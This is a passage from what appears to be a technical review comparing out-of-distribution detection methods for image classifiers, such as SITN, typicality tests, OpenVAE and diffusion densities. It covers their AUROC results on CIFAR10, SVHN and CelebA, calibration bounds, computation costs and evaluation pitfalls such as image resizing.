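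| Known → unknown | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN → CIFAR10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA → CIFAR10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

On CIFAR10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, SITN had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE. SITN did worst on contrast changes (0.60) and fog (0.64).

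SITN also flags some known images with large areas of constant colour, because the flow fails to turn those areas into normally distributed noise. Even a perfect flow guarantees a normal distribution only for known images as a group, so an unknown image can still produce a noise vector that passes both checks.

### Comparison with latent distances

OpenVAE needs class labels, whereas SITN and the typicality test also work on unlabelled data but cannot classify the inputs they accept. The diffusion densities need labels to train their ResNet-18 encoder, but not their density model.

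All these scores allow a cut-off based on held-out known inputs. For SITN, Bomatter and colleagues prove a bound on the false-rejection rate, and their measured rates were close to the targets. The bound is loose. With 5,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, it guarantees only a rate below about 20%, at 95% confidence. SITN's quantiles also cannot distinguish between values beyond the largest calibration value, and 18 images in the CIFAR10 and SVHN test tied at the maximum score. A tail fit can extrapolate beyond the calibration data, but the extrapolation is uncertain. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the Anderson–Darling statistic could combine the two approaches, but Bomatter and colleagues did not try this.

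The methods also treat inputs near the centre differently. OpenVAE accepts a code at a class mean, and the diffusion model's prior density is highest at the centre. But the typicality test can reject an input because its likelihood is unusually high, and SITN would reject a noise vector of zeros because its values have no spread.

Latent distance requires the least computation of these scores because it needs only one pass through the encoder. The exact diffusion density takes 50 solver steps with four network evaluations each, although the network is small. Training it took about 200 minutes on one GPU for CIFAR10 and 1,130 minutes for ImageNet-200. Each of the SITN flows took about 20 hours to train, and every new image requires repeated passes through a large image network. The two statistics add almost no further computation.

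The diffusion densities have the strongest evidence on unknowns that resemble the known classes, but that evidence is mixed. The prior density had an AUROC of 0.885 with CIFAR10 as the known data and CIFAR100 as the unknown, but only 0.591 on unknowns similar to ImageNet-200. Neither Bomatter and colleagues nor the OpenVAE studies held out classes from a single dataset. Wang and colleagues found that simple correlations between pixels often separate the standard dataset pairs, so a method can succeed on them without recognising new objects.

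Resizing images can also inflate a detector's score. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector that had an AUROC of 0.999 for CIFAR10 against CelebA when its developers enlarged the smaller images, which blurred them. The AUROC fell to 0.502 when they shrank the larger images instead. The OpenVAE workshop study also enlarged its small clothing images, so blur may have helped its detectors separate clothing from photographs.

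None of these studies compares its method directly with an extreme value fit to latent distances. Järve and colleagues include distance-based detectors, but none with a fitted tail, and Bomatter and colleagues compare SITN only with likelihood-based scores. The most similar experiments trained on images of clothing and tested on digits. With a variational autoencoder, the typicality test flagged 37% of pairs of digits and 96% of batches of 25, while OpenVAE flagged about 96% of single digits. The networks, training labels and false-rejection rates also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the score alone. SITN and OpenVAE were both tested on CIFAR10 after training on SVHN, but SITN's result is an AUROC and OpenVAE's is a detection rate at a single cut-off, so the two cannot be compared directly.
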